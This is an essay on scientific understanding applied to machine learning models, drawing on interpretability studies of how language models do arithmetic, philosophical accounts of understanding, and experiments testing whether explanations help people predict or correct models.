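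Kvanvig would look for connections, and the circuit connects some otherwise puzzling facts. Llama gets many questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. October is the tenth month, so the correct total here is 30. When Feucht and colleagues copied the total from such questions into an ordinary sum, it was correct 63% of the time. Llama can therefore add correctly and still fail to convert 30 into June. Someone who sees this understands how Llama adds better than how it answers questions about months, because nobody has worked out how it does the conversion.

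De Regt's test is also easier to pass with the dials than with a list of neurons. A reader who pictures the dials can tell without calculating that the model will confuse neighbouring numbers if the smallest dial stops working. How much the picture helps depends on the reader, since people who have worked with waves may find the formula for the angles just as natural.

Khalifa would be most impressed by the evidence against the twelve-month circle. On that circle, 9 and 21 are the same point, because both lead to September. If the model added by moving round the circle, copying the result of either question into an ordinary sum should have had the same effect. The two questions produced different numbers, as expected if the model adds first and finds the month later. Feucht and colleagues considered a plausible rival explanation and ran an experiment whose result would have been different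 if the rival were true. Khalifa thinks scientists do this when they gain knowledge of an explanation.

But showing that one circuit works doesn't rule out others that also work. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study by Chen and colleagues, who searched the language model GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that was enough for a task. They found several with little overlap, and when they excluded any one connection, the model could still do the task another way. Llama's 28 neurons are harder to replace, since accuracy fell to 24% without them, but something else must produce the remaining right answers. For Khalifa, a person who also knew about any backup circuits would grasp more of the explanatory nexus.

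A model's own account of its reasoning can fail in the way the loan examples suggest. Queloz and Beckmann report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates that the total is near 92, and the other uses the last digits to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. This description is easy to use and gives the right total. A user who didn't know about these paths would have no reason to reject it, and even de Regt could reject it only because researchers have observed what happens inside the model.

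### Is there one right description?

Other studies describe addition differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that models have separate circuits for hundreds, tens and units. If so, copying the units circuit from a sum that equals 582 into one that equals 347 should change the answer to 342. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds neurons for the last digit and for the tens digit in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. These neurons resemble features that researchers had found in Claude.

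Khalifa's account requires knowing whether these explanations are rivals, which the evidence should decide between, or parts of a larger explanation. Some clearly fit together. A number's position on the dial with ten places is its last digit, so a neuron for the last digit and a neuron for that dial may be doing the same thing. The dials with 20, 50 and 100 places are harder to match with separate digits, because a number's position on each depends on both its tens digit and its units digit.

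Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. They often talk about finding a network's "true" parts, and they worry when the same method gives them more or fewer parts depending on its settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that philosophers can help with problems like this. They reply that biologists study an animal's organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, without looking for one correct way to divide it. In their view, researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

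This supports treating the dial and digit descriptions as compatible where possible. Someone who wants to know why a model confuses 14 with 15 may do better with dials, and someone who wants to know why it got only the tens wrong may do better with digits. But a useful description can be false. Although the twelve-month circle would be a convenient explanation of how Llama answers questions about months, Feucht and colleagues' experiments count against it.

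Williams and colleagues also consider the objection that researchers can do the philosophy themselves. They answer that researchers would then have to rediscover useful distinctions that philosophers already have. One of their examples concerns "beliefs" in language models. Some researchers found that they could tell from a model's internal state whether an input sentence was true, and described this as finding what the model believed. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that information in a system isn't a belief unless the system uses it. Later researchers changed the information to see whether the model's outputs changed too.

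The case of the months shows why this distinction matters for explanations. Llama does represent the months in a circle, but a researcher who found only the circle would have described that representation correctly and still been wrong about how the model adds to months. She also couldn't safely apply what she learned about Llama's dials to another model, even one with the same dials. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that language models can represent numbers in similar ways and still differ fundamentally in the structure they have learned.

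## Testing whether an explanation has produced understanding

A loan applicant who has read the bank's rule will probably say he understands why the model refused him, but his saying so is weak evidence that he does. Many people who see bicycles every day draw the chain around both wheels when asked to sketch one. Nobody could steer such a bicycle, because the chain would stop the front wheel from turning to the side. People who think they know a lot about bicycles make fewer of these mistakes, but the correlation is weak.

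### What people say about their own understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that people lowered their ratings sharply along the way and were often shocked by their own ignorance. For example, someone may feel as though she has a labelled diagram of a helicopter in her head, then find she can say little more than that the blades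 turn and lift it.

Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately than their understanding of how things work. General overconfidence therefore doesn't fully explain why people overestimate that understanding.

A more recent version of the experiment is a reason for caution about what the ratings measure. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people in the United States and Canada to rate their understanding of six devices, including a zipper, a speedometer and a helicopter. Each person then tried to explain one device and rated all six again. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device they had explained, but it also fell from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five.

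The researchers then repeated the experiment with 327 people and added a control group, who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything:

| What people rated | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device they had explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Devices they had not explained | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Any device, after copying the text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |

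About half of the drop therefore seems to come from rating the same thing twice. The rest depends on having tried to explain something, almost regardless of what it was. Someone who struggles to explain a zipper learns nothing new about her knowledge of helicopters, but she still lowers her rating for helicopters. Her second rating may be no more accurate than her first. Meyers and colleagues compared ratings with later ratings, so their results can't show how well anybody understood the devices.

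Ylikoski lists four causes that Keil suggested for the illusion. People confuse what they can see in front of them with what they know. They learn what a part does and assume they also know how it does it. They don't know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't tell how far they are from having one. And they rarely have to explain anything, so they seldom find out that they can't.

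All four could affect people who receive explanations of a machine learning model. While a saliency map is on the screen, a doctor can point to its bright pixels without knowing what the network does with them. A fire officer who reads "wind 30, dry days 20" learns which inputs mattered, and may assume he also knows how the network combines them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests a further cause, that people may think they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. It adds that trust in a source can make a shallow explanation seem deep.

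### A benchmark for people and machines

De Regt's test of understanding is whether scientists can foresee a theory's consequences without exact calculation. The test doesn't depend on how they feel, and researchers have used it as a starting point for work on AI.

Mario Krenn and colleagues applied de Regt's criterion for understanding in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* in 2022. They collected dozens of stories from scientists and distinguished three ways in which computers might contribute to understanding. A computer can serve as a microscope, by simulating things that nobody can observe. It can also serve as a muse. In a search for the structure of ammonia under very high pressure, a computer found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers had expected densely packed NH₃. The researchers recognised this as a reaction familiar from acid-base chemistry,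 and could then use the idea for other substances without running simulations. In both roles, people do the understanding. In the third role, the computer itself understands, but in 2022 Krenn and colleagues had found no example of this.

In one proposed test of understanding, a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a scientific theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart, the teacher counts as understanding the theory.

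Barman, Caron and colleagues, including de Regt himself, criticise this test in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). A teacher who understood the theory perfectly would fail if the student were a poor learner, and a teacher who understood nothing could pass by making the student equally wrong. The result would also depend on the referee, since the test doesn't specify which explanations to compare or in what contexts. Barman and colleagues would instead test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately.

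Their main proposal is a benchmark with three kinds of question. They use a weight on a spring as one of their examples:

| Kind of question | Example | What a good answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| What | What is the charge of the electron? | Finding the right information |
| Why | Why do both hedgehogs and bears hibernate? | Putting information together into an explanation |
| What if | What would happen to the time a weight on a spring takes to bounce if the spring were stiffer? | Using an explanation to work out a different case |

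Physicists calculate the time for one bounce, T, from the mass of the weight, m, and the stiffness of the spring, k:

T = 2π × √(m/k)

A 1 kg weight on a spring with a stiffness of 40 newtons per metre takes about one second to bounce up and down once. On a spring four times as stiff, it takes about half a second. A student who understands springs can predict without calculating that the time will be shorter, because a stiffer spring pulls the weight back harder.

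Barman and colleagues also suggest asking what would happen if the spring broke. The weight would obviously fall, but the formula doesn't show this, because a broken spring has no stiffness to put into it. Someone who has only learned to use the formula could answer the first question correctly and be unable to answer the second.

An agent's score would depend on how many questions it answered correctly, and some questions would count for more than others. Experts in each science would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet. They could also include questions that nobody can answer yet, and check a machine's answers once the correct ones are known. In 2024 this was a proposal and included no scores.

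The benchmark fills two gaps in de Regt's account by specifying who is supposed to understand and giving that person or machine a score. It also drops his explicit requirement that the explanation be based on an intelligible theory, so its users don't have to decide what counts as a theory.

Barman and colleagues argue for testing behaviour mainly on the grounds that people already judge one another's understanding this way. A physics teacher marks a student's answers without inspecting her brain. They see no reason why understanding must work the same way in a machine as in a person, so they reject the argument that a language model can't understand because it only predicts the next word.

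A teacher can judge a student's understanding from a few exam answers because she knows a great deal about how students learn and which mistakes they tend to make. She knows much less about a new kind of machine, which weakens the analogy with examinations. That is a reason to ask the machine more questions, and more varied ones, but it doesn't show that questions are the wrong test.

The order of the levels raises a harder problem. Barman and colleagues think that anyone who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions. The student with the formula can answer many what-if questions about stiffer springs and heavier weights, but may still be unable to say why a stiffer spring shortens the bounce. Asking her about the broken spring would reveal this gap, but only if somebody thought to ask.

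### What people can do after receiving an explanation

The before-and-after test suits explanations of machine learning models well, with the recipient as the student and the explanation as the lesson. Researchers also need to compare recipients with people who receive no explanation, since anyone might improve by seeing more of the model's decisions.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran an experiment of this kind in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). About 30 students, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, tried to predict the outputs of two kinds of model. One kind classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used facts about a person to classify whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, the students predicted the model's outputs for new cases, studied explanations of other cases, and then predicted again without seeing explanations.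 In another, they saw a case and the model's output, then predicted its output after the case was changed.

Hase and Bansal compared four methods of explanation and a combination of them, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME, which fits a simple rule near one case, helped students predict the output of the model that judged incomes. A method that showed them a similar example helped them predict how changes to an input would affect a model's output. Students' high ratings of an explanation didn't mean that it had helped them predict anything.

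This is the most direct evidence that how well people feel they understand a model can differ from how well they do when tested on it. The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed modest benefits from the other methods. But choosing among these methods by asking users which one they like would be hard to defend.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied simpler models on a much larger scale in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Across several experiments, 3,800 people saw a model's estimates of apartment prices in New York. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw how much each fact added to the estimated price, while others saw only the facts and the estimate. Participants who saw how the two-fact model calculated its estimates were better at predicting them, but were no more inclined to follow them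 when judging the prices themselves.

The model priced one apartment, which had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, much too high. Surprisingly, people who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting such large mistakes than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded those who saw it.

Predicting a model and correcting it require different knowledge, so this result does not show that seeing inside the model reduced people's understanding. To predict the estimate, a person needs to know how much the model adds for each bathroom. To see that the estimate is too high, she needs to know that few buyers want a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. No explanation of the model contains that fact about apartments, and the one she saw may even have drawn her attention away from it.

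Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for Keil's illusion directly in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They gave people without technical training explanations based on SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Forty people took part with a researcher present and 107 online. Each explanation covered a single prediction, so participants had to piece together how the model behaved in general. They rated their understanding lower after the researchers had examined it. Some of that fall may come from rating the same thing twice, as the bedroom description suggests.

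### What each test measures

The four accounts would each need a different test. The table applies them to the bank's loan model:

| Account | What a tester could ask | How someone could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | Why did the person who owed 24 get a loan when the person who owed 20 did not? | Reciting an answer she has read |
| Grimm | What would the model do if the applicant earned 50? | Remembering a similar case |
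| De Regt | Without calculating, would a pay cut help or hurt? | Guessing from common sense about loans |
| Khalifa | What shows that the model uses the ratio and not the postcode? | Repeating an expert's reasons |

Hase and Bansal's test with changed cases comes closest to measuring understanding as Grimm describes it. Their other test measures it less directly, since a student might predict a new case by comparing it with one she remembers. Nobody in these experiments had to weigh rival explanations of the model against evidence, so the experiments barely measure understanding as Khalifa defines it.

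Testing whether users catch a model's errors measures pragmatic understanding, which is roughly the ability to do something. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, distinguishes this from explanatory and objectual understanding. An estate agent who knows when to ignore a pricing model has pragmatic understanding of it, even if she can't say how it arrives at a price. For many users this is the most important kind of understanding, and the apartment experiment suggests that an explanation can damage it.

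None of these tests can detect whether an explanation was right only by luck. Bank employees who learned the true lending rule from an unreliable tool would give the same answers as employees who learned it from a reliable one. For Grimm, then, a perfect score is evidence of understanding but doesn't guarantee it.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues discuss views on which understanding depends partly on how someone acquired an ability, as well as on what the ability is. They imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another woman, also called Alex, is so similar that talking to her would have left the therapist in the same state. If the therapist understands only the Alex it has met, no test of its present abilities could show this. With the bank's employees, a researcher would have to test the tools, for instance by trying them on models whose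 rules she already knows.

The tests also cover only a small part of what there is to understand. Twenty questions about ordinary applicants would not reveal that an employee doesn't know how the model treats applicants with no income. Barman and colleagues recommend varied and representative questions, which helps. But whoever writes the questions has to know which cases are important, and with a large neural network, perhaps nobody knows that in advance.

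### Do the models themselves understand?

Language models can sit the same tests. Barman and colleagues mentioned in 2024 that some already did better in physics than a college student after one semester, and models have improved greatly since. Chen and colleagues use an imaginary case to show why a score alone doesn't settle whether a model understands. One program predicts how far an object falls by looking up past measurements in a table. Another uses the formula

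distance = ½ × g × time²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The program with the table gets 83% of the questions right and the program with the formula gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. If the score is what understanding consists in, the table wins. But if someone asks about a time that isn't in the table, only the program with the formula can answer. A tester who cares about abilities can therefore prefer the formula without looking inside either program, provided that she asks new questions. A tester who thinks understanding depends on what is inside will treat even those answers as indirect evidence.

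Some researchers look for understanding by checking whether an AI system has a world model, an internal representation that keeps track of objects and how they change. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that a world model is not enough for human-level understanding, though they don't deny that AI can understand. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the number is 641, one particular domino never falls. Someone could trace every domino and explain that this one stayed up because none of its neighbours fell, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime. A person who grasps this knows at once that the same domino will stay up for 643, which is also prime. Someone who tracks dominoes can get the same answer by following them all again, so a test that counts only right answers would not distinguish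 the two people. De Regt's demand for reasoning without exact calculation comes closer to distinguishing them. Gupta and Pruthi consider adding "641 is prime" to the world model, but object that a world model that can include any abstract idea no longer explains much.

Passing a test may also show less about a model than about a person. When a student explains a disease well, her teacher can usually expect her to predict its course and spot a wrong diagnosis too. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is risky with language models, because many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel and different ones may handle different tasks. They reject the words "fragmented" and "fractured", which Freeborn (2026) uses to describe AI understanding, because they suggest that something has broken. Having several mechanisms can make a model more robust, since one may work when another fails.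 A model can also give a wrong answer even though one of its mechanisms is sound, as when Llama adds the months correctly and then names the wrong one.

Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual patient. Even if the model scored 95% on a medical benchmark, it may rely on shortcuts that fail for this patient. The doctor could check how the model did on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which is what she is using the model to find out. Evidence about how the model reached its answer would help her more. Without it, she can at least ask the model what would follow if one symptom were absent or a treatment failed, and compare its answers with what she already knows about the possible diseases.
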